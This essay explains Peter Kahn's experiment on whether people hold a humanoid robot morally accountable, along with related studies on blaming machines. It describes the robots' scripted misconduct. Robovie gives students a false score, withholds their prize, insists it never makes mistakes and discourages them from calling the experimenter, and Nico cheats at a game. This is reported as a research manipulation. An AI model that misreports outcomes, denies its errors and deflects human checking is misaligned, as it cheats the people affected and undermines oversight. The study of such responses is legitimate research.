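# Peter H. Kahn Jr. on whether people hold robots morally accountable for harm

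## How the experiment made a robot wrong a person

In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), the psychologist Peter H. Kahn Jr. and nine co-authors reported an experiment in which a humanoid robot wrongly denied each of 40 students a $20 prize. Of these students, 65 percent held the robot morally accountable, at least to some degree. The students held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give them their change.

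Being morally accountable here means being open to blame and answerable for a harm. Kahn has spent much of his career studying how people relate to machines and to nature. He holds posts in psychology and in environmental and forest sciences, according to the University of Washington's *Peter Kahn* page, and directs the university's Human Interaction with Nature and Technological Systems (HINTS) Laboratory. The robot, Robovie, comes from the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute (ATR) in Japan, where two of the co-authors, Takayuki Kanda and Hiroshi Ishiguro, worked. It has a roughly human shape, with arms and no feet, and can speak and move about a room.

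When the University of Washington announced the results, Kahn described the question as whether people think of a robot as "just a tool" or as "some form of a technological being" that can answer for its actions. He and his co-authors had in mind a household robot that breaks a family heirloom, a semi-autonomous car that causes an accident, and a fighting robot that kills civilians by mistake. They were studying what people believe, and a survey of students cannot settle whether a robot could deserve blame.

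### Earlier work on blaming machines

Two computer scientists, Friedman and Millett, wanted to learn whether people mean it when they say "it's the computer's fault". For *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995), they interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates for an hour and a half each. The students considered a computer that gives a cancer patient too much radiation and one that rejects a qualified job applicant. The interviewers also varied how much human oversight each system had. In one version nobody intervened. In the other two, the system was run either by someone with little standing or expertise, such as a hospital orderly, or by someone with real authority, such as the attending physician.

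Most of the students (83 percent) thought that computers could make decisions or have intentions, but everyone who said computers could make decisions also said that their decision-making differed from that of humans. Twenty-one percent consistently blamed the computer for the error. Human oversight made no significant difference to this result, but because at most six students blamed the computer, the study had little chance of detecting a difference.

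The students' reasons matter more than the percentage. In 96 percent of their justifications for blaming the computer, they cited its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, they cited a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence, in 80 percent of their justifications. A student who "blamed" the computer may therefore have meant little more than that it helped cause the harm, as someone might blame a storm for a power cut.

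Those students were judging imaginary cases. In 2010 Elaine Short, Justin Hart and two colleagues at Yale had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot, Nico, that cheated in some versions of the game. They reported the experiment in *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot*. Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe three versions. In the control version Nico played 20 ordinary rounds. In the "verbal cheat" version it declared itself the winner of three rounds that it had lost or tied. In the "action cheat" version it did the same and also changed its hand to the winning sign. Players took the false announcements for a malfunction. When Nico changed its hand, they thought it was cheating, became more engaged and attributed more agency to it, meaning that they saw it as acting on its own intentions. Players also rated the interaction as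 less fair and honest in both cheating versions, as Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) note in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*.

A later experiment from the same laboratory partly supports the link between cheating and agency. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) had 80 people play 30 rounds against a robot. Depending on the group, the robot twice cheated, cursed, insulted the player or, as a control, stretched its hand. All three offences provoked visible emotion, but only the cheating group described the robot as an agent significantly more often than the control group did. However, the cheating group did not differ significantly from the cursing or insult groups when compared directly, so cheating may not be as special as the first result suggests.

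Robovie's offence would resemble the version that Nico's players had blamed on a fault. Robovie would announce a false score, with no hand movement to give it away.

### Why a lost prize counts as a moral harm

The researchers needed the robot to do something that people would treat as a moral offence, not just an annoyance, and they took their criteria from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (Gary, 2014), a dissertation by one of the co-authors, sets out Turiel's theory that people sort their social knowledge into distinct domains from childhood on. In this theory, moral judgments concern welfare, fairness and rights, and people take them to hold everywhere, whatever an authority decides. Conventional rules come from custom or authority, and a group can change them by agreement.

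Interviewers can test for the difference by asking whether an act would still be wrong in a place where everybody does it. Kahn's group had used this test in an earlier study of whether a person can wrong a robot. In front of 90 children and teenagers, an experimenter cut short Robovie's turn in a game and then sent it into a closet over its objections. Eighty-eight percent called the interruption unfair to Robovie. When the interviewers supposed that people in Papua New Guinea customarily interrupt robots' games, 66 percent still judged it unfair there.

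For the accountability study, the researchers reversed the situation and had the robot do the wrong. Moral offences typically involve physical, material or psychological harm, or unfairness. Losing $20 is a material harm, and a student who earned the money and lost it because of a false count can readily see the loss as unfair too. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2013) give this rationale for the design in *Coding Manual for the Study*. The harm was small compared with a death on a battlefield, but it happened to the participants themselves, whereas Friedman and Millett's students had only heard about a patient and a job seeker.

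### The session

A researcher in another room controlled Robovie's speech and movement, but to the students the robot seemed to act by itself. Roboticists call this the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain in the story. It let the researchers take each student through the same sequence of events while keeping the conversation plausible.

They built that sequence from 13 "interaction patterns", units of social behaviour that they describe in general terms and then adapt to the occasion. An introduction, for example, is a pattern that people carry out with a handshake in some cultures and a bow in others. The list runs from introductions and polite conversation through a compliment and a joke to two patterns called "Claiming Responsibility" and "Asserting Authority".

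An experimenter introduced the student to Robovie by name, and Robovie asked to shake hands. For 34 percent of the participants, a malfunction kept Robovie's arm from rising properly, so they began the session with some evidence that Robovie could go wrong. The coding manual has separate entries for people who grabbed the arm as it swung, took hold of the other arm or reached out into the air.

Robovie then led the student to a bonsai tree and said it had been interested in bonsai for a long time. It talked about the history of the art and asked the student to bend down and look at the tree from eye level. In a staged dispute, Robovie said the tree was by an artist connected with a bonsai collection near Seattle, and the experimenter objected that the artist was from Portland, Oregon, and claimed to have a good memory. Robovie stood by its account and reminded the experimenter of what the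 woman who delivered the plants had told them. The experimenter then remembered, conceded the point and apologised. The exchange let the student see Robovie be right about something a person had misremembered.

On the way to a wall map, Robovie said it worried about how quickly some outdoor bonsai were dying, and asked whether the student felt the same. It asked the student to move a ball out of its path and to point to Japan and China on the map. The experimenter then pretended to have forgotten the game materials and went to fetch them. After eight seconds of silence, Robovie said it had enjoyed the conversation. It complimented the student's shoes and said it would wear shoes just like them if it had feet. It apologised for trying to joke as the experimenter came back.

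The game was a visual scavenger hunt. The student chose a card with 20 items and had two minutes to spot as many as possible around the room, calling out each one and marking it off. Finding seven would win $20. Robovie kept the time and the tally, and the experimenter left before the clock started, so no other person was in the room to check the count. The researchers had designed and piloted the game so that everybody would find more than seven items, and according to the University of Washington, every student found at least seven.

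### The transgression

The researchers named what happened after Robovie called time "the transgression." Robovie began kindly, telling the student that they had done a great job and found some tricky items, and that many players get stuck after a few. Then it said that the student had found only five, too few for the prize, and apologized. From this point its lines depended on what the student did.

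If the student accepted the result, Robovie asked whether they were upset and consoled them by saying that most people win, but not all. If the student said they had found enough items, Robovie gave three replies, pausing for an answer after each. First it said, "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that", and repeated the figure of five. Next it told the student that they must be mistaken and had seemed nervous during the game. Finally it said that, from what it had seen, the student had not won, and added, "I am responsible for making this judgment." The script had further lines for particular objections.

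| What the student did | Robovie's scripted reply |
|---|---|
| Asked for the experimenter | There is no need for the experimenter; "I'm the one responsible." |
| Said that Robovie was malfunctioning | It has done this with many undergraduates and never made a mistake; perhaps the student checked off the items wrongly. |
| Said that Robovie must have made a mistake | It has played the game many times without a mistake; could the student be mistaken? |
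| Called the result unfair | "How is this unfair?" |
| Showed the card with the items crossed off | It can see the crossed-out items, but it accurately recalls only five. |
| Asked which items it had counted | It kept track of the number and not of the particular items. |

No branch led Robovie to admit an error or award the $20. In its reply about malfunctions, Robovie also rejected the explanation that Nico's players had settled on when that robot announced false results. Robovie's repeated claim to be responsible may have affected the blame it later received.

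The argument stopped when a second experimenter came in and said it was time for an interview. The experimenter came in once the student and Robovie had resolved the matter, the student had said nothing for ten seconds, the student had raised their voice in anger, or the dialogue had begun to repeat itself.

### How the students behaved

The journalist Evan Ackerman, in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*, reports that 92 percent of the students gave what the researchers called "rich" replies when talking with Robovie before the game. The coding manual has three levels of reply. A "minimal" reply is one that a caller might give to an automated telephone system. An "extended" reply keeps the conversation going within ordinary etiquette, such as thanking Robovie for the compliment. A "rich" reply goes beyond etiquette. One student answered the remark about shoes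 by suggesting that Robovie might get feet soon, and another, when Robovie asked how they were, mentioned having a cold and asked how Robovie was.

The standard for "rich" was fairly low. The manual counts a student's remark that the shoes came from Vietnam. People also chat this way to their pets, so the 92 percent figure is better evidence of how easily the students started talking with Robovie than of what they thought it was.

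The mood changed when Robovie gave the false score. "Most argued with Robovie," Heather Gary told the University of Washington, and some accused it of lying or cheating. TIME transcribed part of one session from the laboratory's video. The student told Robovie that it was wrong, and Robovie repeated that the count was five. The student replied that Robovie was lying, because the student had said every item aloud.

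Coders marked a student as objecting if he or she disputed the result at any time during the transgression. Kahn and colleagues counted an objection as accusatory if it claimed that Robovie was misleading the student on purpose, as in "You're lying!" or "I think you rigged the test." They counted "I got eleven" and flat statements that Robovie was wrong as non-accusatory. They also put "You're one stubborn robot!" in this group, since a stubborn scorekeeper may be sincere. Coders also noted from the video whether students looked around for a person, held up their card for Robovie to see, moved closer to it or turned away.

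The difference between the two kinds of objection is similar to the one Nico's players had drawn between a malfunction and a cheat. Telling Robovie that it has miscounted reports an error, as a person might with any faulty device, while calling it a liar implies that it knows the true score and is hiding it. But people also shout at frozen computers, and an accusation made during an argument may not be meant literally. The second experimenter led each student to an adjacent room, where the first questioned them for 50 minutes about what kind of thing Robovie was and how much they blamed it.

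## How participants ranked Robovie between a vending machine and a human

The interviewer first asked how Robovie was like a living being and how it was like a technology, and then whether it was one, the other or something in between. Ten questions about its mind followed, such as whether Robovie could think, whether it had feelings and whether it was conscious. Another ten were about social life, such as whether the students might go to Robovie for comfort if they were sad, and whether it could be their friend or their enemy. The interviewer also asked whether it would be all right to own or sell Robovie, whether it should vote in American presidential elections and whether it had free will.

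The interviewer asked nearly the same questions about Robovie, a vending machine and a human. Questions such as "Can a vending machine be interested in Bonsai trees?" let the researchers check how students were using words. If a student said that a vending machine can think, the same answer about Robovie would mean little. Students had to explain most of their answers about Robovie, but a yes or no was usually enough for the vending machine and the human.

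Students next rated how responsible the human, Robovie and the vending machine were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely), with half points allowed. They then rated how accountable each one was in the same way. The interviewers had an example to explain the difference between the two words, but they did not always give it at the same time. Kahn and colleagues have separate codes for students who heard it at the start, near the end or never.

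Some students distinguished responsibility from accountability. One, apparently talking about the human, gave a three or four for responsibility and a six or seven for accountability, because "you should have been listening to me." Others treated the two as the same. One student, explaining a high score for Robovie, spoke of both "placing blame" and being "responsible." The published ranking is for accountability, but some students may have been rating something closer to responsibility.

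The interviewer revealed that a person had been controlling Robovie only after participants had given their ratings. Just before revealing this, the interviewer mentioned someone who suspected it and asked whether that person was right. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues asked a similar question of the children who had watched Robovie go into the closet, and 81 percent rejected the suggestion.

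### The ratings and the two comparisons

The human in the comparison was a scorer who made the same error as Robovie and so cost the student the same prize. The vending machine only failed to give change. Of the 40 students, 26 (65 percent) attributed "some level" of moral accountability to Robovie. Robovie's average rating was significantly below the human's and above the vending machine's. Kahn and colleagues report this order in the coding manual's summary of results but give no average scores, so the summary doesn't show whether Robovie's rating was closer to the human's or the machine's.

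"Some level" probably means any score above 1, since 1 stood for "not at all accountable". If so, a student who gave Robovie a 2 counts towards the 65 percent just as much as one who gave it a 7, and the figure could be high even if most of those students blamed the robot only a little.

With 40 people, the percentage is also imprecise. One standard way to measure this is the Wilson interval, which contains every true proportion *p* that is reasonably compatible with the observed 0.65. For 95 percent confidence, those are the values that satisfy

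|0.65 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 40).

Solving for *p* gives a range from 0.495 to 0.779. In a passage that Ackerman quotes, the researchers suggest that "the majority of people" may come to see a robot as partly accountable. The students' answers fit that prediction, but they also fit an even split. The interval accounts only for chance in who took part, not for any differences between undergraduates and other groups, such as older people or people who work with robots.

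The comparisons have a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. Robovie had just cost the students $20 and argued with them about it, but they only imagined the human and the vending machine. Their annoyance could have raised Robovie's score, making it seem closer to a human and further from a machine than it otherwise would. The students may also have imagined a milder human, such as one who miscounts but doesn't then deny ever making mistakes.

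The vending machine differed from Robovie in more ways. It kept some change, usually much less than $20, because of a mechanical fault. It made no judgment about the student and gave the student no false information. Kahn and colleagues chose this harm to match what a vending machine can do, which is sensible because people don't expect one to keep score. But the gap between Robovie and the vending machine could then come from the kind of harm as well as the kind of machine. A screen that displayed a score of five and refused to pay out would have been a closer match, as would an actor playing a human scorer who followed Robovie's script.

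The comparisons in the closet study were more even because the researchers asked about the same act, putting something into a closet, for Robovie, a person and a broom. However, the children had watched only Robovie go in.

The interview form lists the human first, Robovie second and the vending machine third on each scale. A student who has just given the human a 6 and sees that the vending machine is next may put Robovie in the middle because that part of the scale is still unused. Asking separate groups about each would have avoided this, but would have taken many more participants.

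### What the students thought Robovie was

The students split almost evenly over what kind of thing Robovie was. Gary reports that 47.5 percent (19 students) called it a technology and 52.5 percent (21 students) called it something between a technology and a living being, so none called it a living being. Her figures and Ackerman's also show that the students attributed some traits to Robovie more often than others.

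| What students believed about Robovie | Share |
|---|---|
| They could forgive it if it upset them | 78% |
| It could think | 73% |
| It could be their friend | 70% |
| It could generally be trusted | 63% |
| They might like its company if they were lonely | 63% |
| It was conscious | 50% |
| It had emotions | About 30% |

On the combined scales for mental and social traits, Robovie again scored significantly above the vending machine and below the human. On individual items, far more students believed Robovie could think than believed it had emotions, so many of them must have seen it as able to reason but not feel. A majority also said they could trust Robovie, even though it had just given them a false score and refused to correct it.

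These percentages all come from the same 40 people, which limits how the beliefs can overlap. Twenty-six students held Robovie accountable, but only 21 called it something in between, so at least five must have held it accountable while classing it as a technology. Only about 12 students granted it emotions, so at least about 14 held it accountable without doing so. For these students, holding Robovie somewhat accountable did not depend on believing that it was partly alive or could feel guilt.

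Ackerman found it curious that more students said they could forgive Robovie than held it accountable, since people normally forgive only those they blame. This may be partly because the interviewer asked about an imaginary offence rather than the lost prize. The students' explanations point to another reason. One compared Robovie to "a little baby" that nobody can get mad at for breaking something, and added that this was "not the same as social forgiveness." Another found Robovie easy to forgive because it was "kind of like childish" and could not learn as humans do. In ordinary moral thinking, this is excusing, or deciding that someone was not really to blame, whereas forgiving means giving up resentment against someone who was. A student who said yes to the forgiveness question could have meant either, so the 78 percent is weak evidence that students saw Robovie as a wrongdoer.

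### The reasons they gave

The interviews filled about 800 single-spaced pages. Three of the researchers met over three months to develop a set of categories from 13 of the 40 interviews, and the team then used these to code all 40. For each question, a coder recorded the student's answer, such as yes, no or leaning towards one of them, and then classified the reason for it. The six main families of reasons covered what a thing is made of or does, its mental life, its social abilities, conventions, morality, and the student's own interests or mistakes. Within most families, the coder also noted whether the student affirmed or denied a quality.

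One of the moral reasons was accountability, and students who held Robovie accountable often pointed to its control over the result. One student, who would have given Robovie a six or a seven, said, "The mistake falls to him." Another chose the same scores because "he holds in his hands my twenty dollars". When discussing free will, a third said that Robovie "chose to fail me" without anyone telling it to.

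These answers express more than one kind of blame. "The mistake falls to him" could mean only that Robovie played a part in causing the harm, which is mostly why Friedman and Millett's students had blamed computers. The student with the $20 in mind seems to mean that a scorekeeper who controls a prize has a duty to count properly. Only the remark about choosing implies that the false score was deliberate.

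Some students doubted that a programmed machine could be fully to blame. One was inclined to forgive Robovie because "I don't really know like what he's programmed to do". Others looked for fault in themselves. "Maybe I wasn't talking loud enough," one suggested, and another, who had not put up a defence, could not call Robovie entirely accountable. A student who did not hold Robovie responsible at all compared the situation to people yelling at their computers when they should have read the manual.

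Students did not always give the human the maximum of seven either. One gave the human a five or a six, since people make mistakes and the scorer might not have heard. Another insisted on a seven, because society expects people to answer for everything they do and say. Students had less sympathy for the vending machine but also blamed it less. One said it "doesn't have any ability to make judgments" and there is no point in asking it for the money back. By that standard, Robovie was open to blame in a way the vending machine was not, because it could answer when students argued with it.

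Kahn and colleagues quote these remarks to illustrate their categories. They do not say how many students gave each reason, so the quotations show only the range of opinion. If a student both affirmed and denied a quality of the same kind, coders kept only the affirmation. In the manual's example, "he can talk, but he can't communicate" becomes "he can talk". This rule simplifies the data but removes some of the hesitation that would help explain a middling score.

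Under the other, stricter rule, coders left a reason unclassified if they could not tell what it meant. One student said that Robovie could be an enemy because "He wronged me today." The coders set this answer aside because "wronged" might have referred to a miscount rather than a moral offence, although it sounds like the moral accusation the experiment was designed to detect.

### A new category of being?

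Kahn's group had already proposed an explanation for why people place a robot between a person and a machine. In *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011), they suggested that robots with humanlike personalities may belong to a new ontological category, meaning a new basic kind of thing. Under this New Ontological Category Hypothesis, people hesitate over whether Robovie is alive because the available categories don't fit it, not because they are confused about those categories. *NOC NOC, Who’s There* (2017), a book chapter, takes up the idea again.

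The group bases its case on several studies in which people combined judgments that do not normally go together. Kahn and two colleagues had analysed more than 3,000 postings in online forums about AIBO, a robot dog. Seventy-five percent of the members called AIBO a technology, but 60 percent also said it had mental states. In the closet study, 54 percent of the children said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98 percent for a person and none for a broom. Most of the children still thought a person could own or sell Robovie. When the researchers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38 percent would not say yes or no, and one child called it "half living, half not."

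Kahn and colleagues compare this to showing someone an orange object and asking whether it is red or yellow. The person may understand the question and still say neither, or both, because orange is a mix of the two colours with its own name. The researchers call their own answer "highly speculative".

One objection is that people are only playing along. Severson and Carlson (2010) ask whether children who attribute thoughts to a robot mean it or are pretending, as they would with a doll. The psychologist Herbert Clark had made a similar point about adults, who get involved in the lives of characters in a play without mistaking them for real people. Kahn's group replied that the children in the closet study largely kept to their views for an hour, even when an interviewer pressed them to explain. They also cited an experiment in which Severson asked children whether they had to pretend that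 a robot dinosaur could feel. The children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about the robot.

This is a fair reply to the charge of pretending, but sincere people can be unsure or disagree with each other, and either could put Robovie in the middle. Suppose the average accountability score were exactly 4. Twenty students could have given Robovie a 1 and twenty a 7. All 40 could have chosen 4 because they had no idea what to say. Or all 40 could have been confident that Robovie was the sort of thing that is partly accountable. Only the last would support the hypothesis, and we can't tell from the average alone which one happened.

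| Source of the middle average | Individual scores | What a second interview would find |
|---|---|---|
| A divided sample | Groups near the bottom and the top | Each group confident and keeping to its view |
| Unsure individuals | Mostly near the middle | Low confidence and changed answers |
| A new category | Mostly near the middle | High confidence and steady answers, also for similar robots |

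The results from Kahn's group suggest that the sample was at least partly divided. Fourteen students gave Robovie no accountability. If that means a score of 1, the lowest on the scale, they cannot have ranked it above the vending machine, and the three-way ranking did not hold for at least a third of the students. Other students gave Robovie a 6 or a 7. The closet study also found distinct groups when the researchers sorted the children by their answers. About a third scored Robovie high as a mental, social and moral being, while 28 percent gave it moderate to low scores on all three.

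The even split over Robovie's nature supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because the interviewer had offered "something in-between" as one of three answers, and a student could choose it out of caution. The children in the closet study who wouldn't call Robovie either living or not living are better evidence, since the researchers report asking only whether it was a living being. Many of the students also explained their answers by comparing Robovie to familiar things, including a parrot, a domesticated pet, a plant that prefers sunny days and a vacuum cleaner. One placed it between a pet and a friend. People who make such different comparisons may still be looking for a category, or they may be managing without a new one, just as people talk easily about plants, which are alive but don't think.

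The stronger evidence for the hypothesis is the uneven pattern of traits. Most students granted Robovie thought and friendship, and most withheld emotions. If they saw it simply as a weaker version of a person, they should have marked it down by a similar amount on every trait. To show that this pattern marks a real category, researchers would need to find it within individuals, not just in the group's percentages. They could ask people to sort robots, animals, plants and appliances into their own groups, without suggesting labels. If people consistently put social robots together, and then expected an unfamiliar one to have the same mix of abilities and the same partial accountability, the results would support the hypothesis in a way that Robovie's middle ranking cannot.

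## What could have produced the middle ranking

Whether or not students saw Robovie as a new kind of thing, something about it led them to blame it more than a vending machine and less than a person. Unlike a vending machine, Robovie talked, moved around, seemed to make its own decisions, expressed likes and worries, and gave a false score. We can't tell from Kahn and colleagues' experiment which of these differences mattered, because all 40 students met the same robot, with the same script and the same lost prize. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature and keep the rest the same. Later experiments varied several of these features, mostly with other robots and other harms.

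### What Robovie said about its own fault

Robovie told students who argued with it that it was responsible for the result and did not make mistakes. The claim of responsibility may have raised its accountability ratings because some students believed it. The denial of mistakes might have raised the ratings by making Robovie look like a liar, or lowered them by leading students to doubt their own count.

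Students who accepted the score did not hear these lines, so some students were provoked more than others. Comparing the two groups would not show whether the lines increased blame, because those who argued were probably angrier or surer of their count to begin with, and might have blamed Robovie more whatever it said. A fair test would assign students at random to a Robovie that claims responsibility, one that admits it may have miscounted, or one that only announces the score.

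In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) varied how a robot talked about harm it had caused. A small humanoid robot, Nao, told participants that it had once seen a runaway train carrying four miners. It could have switched the train to a side track, where one miner would have died, but it did nothing and the four died. One version of Nao reported this flatly. The other lowered its head, lit its eyes blue and said it felt guilty and ashamed. Both versions admitted what they had done, so the experiment doesn't test the refusal to admit anything that made Robovie so provoking.

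Some indirect evidence bears on that refusal. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with teams of people and robots, in which people blamed each other and not the robot when the robot explained its mistakes, but Robovie gave no explanation. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) cites another study in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves for a mistake to robots that blamed the person, as Robovie did, or the team. But people could prefer a robot that accepts blame and still blame it more.

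### Whether Robovie seemed to act by itself

A hidden person controlled Robovie throughout, so it matters whether the students knew. At the end of the interview, they said whether they agreed with someone who suspected a human operator, but the coding manual's summary of results includes neither their answers nor the number who were surprised to learn the truth.

Those answers would help to interpret the ratings. A student who suspected an operator might have given Robovie a low score because the fault lay with someone else, or a high score because they were really blaming the person speaking through it. Some doubt would remain, because a student who heard that someone else had seen through the trick might be tempted to claim the same.

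Telling people beforehand who is in control is more reliable, and Gary did this in her dissertation, although she studied credit instead of blame. She first had 24 adults work with Robovie on a task for about half an hour. Another 80 adults then watched a four-minute video of one of these sessions. Half of them read that Robovie generated its own behaviour, and the other half read that someone controlled it remotely. Those who read that Robovie generated its own behaviour attributed more agency to it, meaning that they saw it more as a thinking, deciding being. Perceived agency fully mediated the description's effect on credit, meaning that agency predicted how much credit people gave Robovie, and the description had no detectable effect of its own once Gary took agency into account.

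In a further study, Gary separately varied whether Robovie's speech, movement and gaze seemed to be its own. Of the three, speech raised perceived agency. If blame works the same way, Robovie's conversation may have mattered more than its arms or its humanlike shape. But credit may be a poor guide to blame. Stedtler and Leventi point to research showing that people spread responsibility for good outcomes over more people than for bad ones, so someone could credit a robot for a success but look for a person to blame for a failure.

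Lopez-Mobilia (2015), in *Children's Psychological and Moral Attributions to a Humanoid Robot*, tested blame itself. Children aged five and seven watched "Robbie the Robot", also a Nao, destroy a block tower that another child had supposedly built and was saving for later. For some children, an adult appeared to steer Robbie with a device attached by a cable, while for others Robbie seemed to move by itself. The second group attributed more psychological properties to Robbie. Apparent independence also affected accountability indirectly, by making children more likely to think that Robbie had intentions. Children who thought so held it more accountable.

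A second study tested whether the destructive act itself would make Robbie seem more of an agent, as cheating had done for Nico, and found that overall it did not. The Robovie experiment can't rule out such an effect, because every student gave their views on Robovie's mind after it had denied them the prize. A control group whose Robovie counted correctly and awarded the prize would show whether the dispute changed those views.

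The most suggestive result for the middle ranking comes from Furlough and colleagues, whose work Stedtler and Leventi summarise. When participants read about a robot without autonomy, they blamed it about as much as they blamed environmental factors. When the robot was autonomous, they blamed it almost as much as they blamed a human. These results lie close to the two ends of Kahn's comparison. Robovie may have landed between them because students disagreed, or were unsure, about how far it decided things for itself. One student admitted not knowing what Robovie was programmed to do.

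Stedtler and Leventi also cite a conflicting study, in which participants gave more responsibility to partners they thought had less agency. Still, apparent autonomy has better support than the other explanations, because Gary and Lopez-Mobilia each varied it deliberately and traced its effect through people's beliefs about the robot's mind.

### Whether people thought it could feel

Blaming someone usually includes wanting them to feel sorry, which seems pointless if they can't feel anything. This could explain why students blamed Robovie less than a human. Only about 30 percent said Robovie had emotions, but Kahn and colleagues did not vary how emotional it seemed. It told every student that it enjoyed their company and worried about trees.

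Lee and colleagues tried to test this in the experiment with Nao and the miners. They ran it online with 108 American and 106 Dutch participants, and then in a laboratory with 106 people. They measured agency, the capacity to think and plan, separately from "patiency", the capacity to feel. The guilty-sounding Nao scored higher on patiency in all three studies. It also scored higher on agency, by more than a point on a seven-point scale, so the display of guilt changed both.

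The phrase "punish, not blame" in the title of Lee and colleagues' paper gives a misleading idea of the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Americans gave Nao an average of 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment over the miners' deaths. The Dutch gave it 2.59 and 2.18. Both groups therefore blamed the robot slightly more than they wanted to punish it. The phrase refers to a statistical model in which perceived agency and patiency predicted how much people wanted to punish the robot, but not how much they blamed it.

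The same problem affects the laboratory study, which is the most like Kahn's. Its participants sat alone with a Nao robot that experimenters controlled from another room. According to the abstract, they were unwilling to blame or punish it. But the results include no average blame rating, only models that failed to predict blame or punishment. Participants whose anger and disgust rose during the session also tended to blame Nao more, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.35. These correlations are possible only if blame ratings varied, so not everyone can have given Nao the lowest score. The reported results don't contradict Kahn's finding that 65 percent of participants blamed Robovie.

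It is unclear whether perceiving feeling in a robot raises or lowers the blame people give it. In the American sample, people who attributed more feeling to Nao also blamed it more, once Lee and colleagues controlled for what each person would have done at the switch. The result was only just significant (p = 0.049) and did not recur in the Dutch sample. It would fit the idea that a being with feelings is a more suitable target of blame. But a display of guilt can also soften people, and those who met the guilty-sounding Nao in the laboratory reported a larger rise in compassion.

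Gary's last study suggests that people can separate moral judgments about a robot from beliefs about its feelings. She interviewed 48 adults about whether it would be unfair to deny Robovie credit for its work. They were willing to say that Robovie could be in an unfair situation but could not experience unfairness. The study concerns wrongs done to a robot, but its findings match the answers of the students who held Robovie accountable without believing that it had emotions.

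### What kind of wrong it did

Robovie both acted, by announcing a false score, and failed to act, by not handing over the prize. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found that the difference between acting and failing to act can change how robots compare with humans. They ran three online experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 people, using a similar dilemma about a runaway train. Participants read about a human repairman, a robot or an artificial intelligence without a body that either sacrificed one miner to save four or let the four die. Drawings showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid.

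In the first experiment, with neutral wording, average blame was as follows, on a slider that appears to run from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Sacrificed one miner | Let four die |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |

People blamed the mechanical robot about half as much as the human for acting, but slightly more for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical robot looks like something that should calculate and save the larger number. The pattern for the humanoid robot was closer to that for the human. Robovie has a roughly human shape, so students might have judged it by human standards. However, the difference between the two robots was not significant (p = 0.11), and the second experiment did not reproduce the pattern. The third did, but only weakly when there were pictures (p = 0.08).

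Many people refused to blame a machine at all, and this finding is more useful for understanding the Robovie study. Across the three experiments, 23 to 36 percent of participants said in their explanations that an artificial agent was not a proper target of blame, and many of them set the blame slider to zero. In one comparison, where participants saw a single picture, the average blame rating was 27.8 for the mechanical robot and 38.7 for the human. When Malle and Scheutz left out those who rejected the robot as a target, the gap disappeared.

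A similar share of students, 35 percent, did not hold Robovie accountable at all. Even if all the others had rated Robovie the same as the human, this group would have pulled Robovie's average below the human's. To find out whether that happened, researchers would need to report scores separately for students who did and did not accept that a robot can be to blame.

In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) show how much this choice matters. They recruited 555 people for another version of the train dilemma, in which a repairman asks either a human or a robot assistant what to do. Participants rated the assistant's blame from 0 to 10.

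| Advice | Human assistant | Robot assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the train and sacrifice one | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| Leave the train and let four die | 3.39 | 5.26 |

Here people blamed the robot more than the human, most clearly when it advised doing nothing. But Starr and colleagues had first excluded the 38.9 percent of the robot group, about 144 people, who rejected a robot as a target of blame. If all of them had given it a zero, including them would lower the robot's average from about 4.7 to about 2.4, below the human's average of 3.3. Excluding them makes sense for learning how people judge a robot once they accept that it can be blamed. Kahn was asking whether people accept this at all, so his study had to keep such people.

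The robots in both train studies knew that people would die whichever way the train went. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) instead varied whether the agent knew about the harm it might cause. Their 513 online participants each read about "Jarvis", who spreads a fertiliser that can pollute the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the side effect and whether people fell ill or a rainy season prevented this.

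Knowledge affected blame far more than the type of agent did. Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in three of the four combinations, all except the one where it knew nothing and nobody was hurt. Yet they judged its action about as wrong as the human's, and were about as willing to say that it knew what it was doing. The same pattern would explain the middle ranking well if it also held for Robovie. Students could have thought the false score was just as wrong coming from a robot, but hesitated to hold the robot answerable for it. Kahn and colleagues asked students to rate the agent and not the act, so the ratings don't separate these two judgments.

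The Robovie study also left open whether Robovie knew its count was wrong. Some students thought it had miscounted, while others called it a liar. Going by Jarvis, this difference should have strongly affected how much they blamed it. Researchers could test this by showing some students the correct total on Robovie's screen just before it announces five.

Stuart and Kneer also found that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas a worse outcome tends to increase blame for humans. The drop was statistically significant only when the robot knew about the risk, and then only barely (p = 0.047). They favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, the small loss in Kahn's study may have made it easier to blame Robovie, and people might blame it less for a similar mistake that injured someone.

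### Who the robot seemed to be

Stedtler and Leventi argue that blame also depends on the social group a robot seems to belong to. Their paper is a philosophical argument and reports no new experiment. Among other evidence, they cite a study in which men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same. They worry that people will expect robots that seem female to apologise and put things right, and will carry those expectations over to women.

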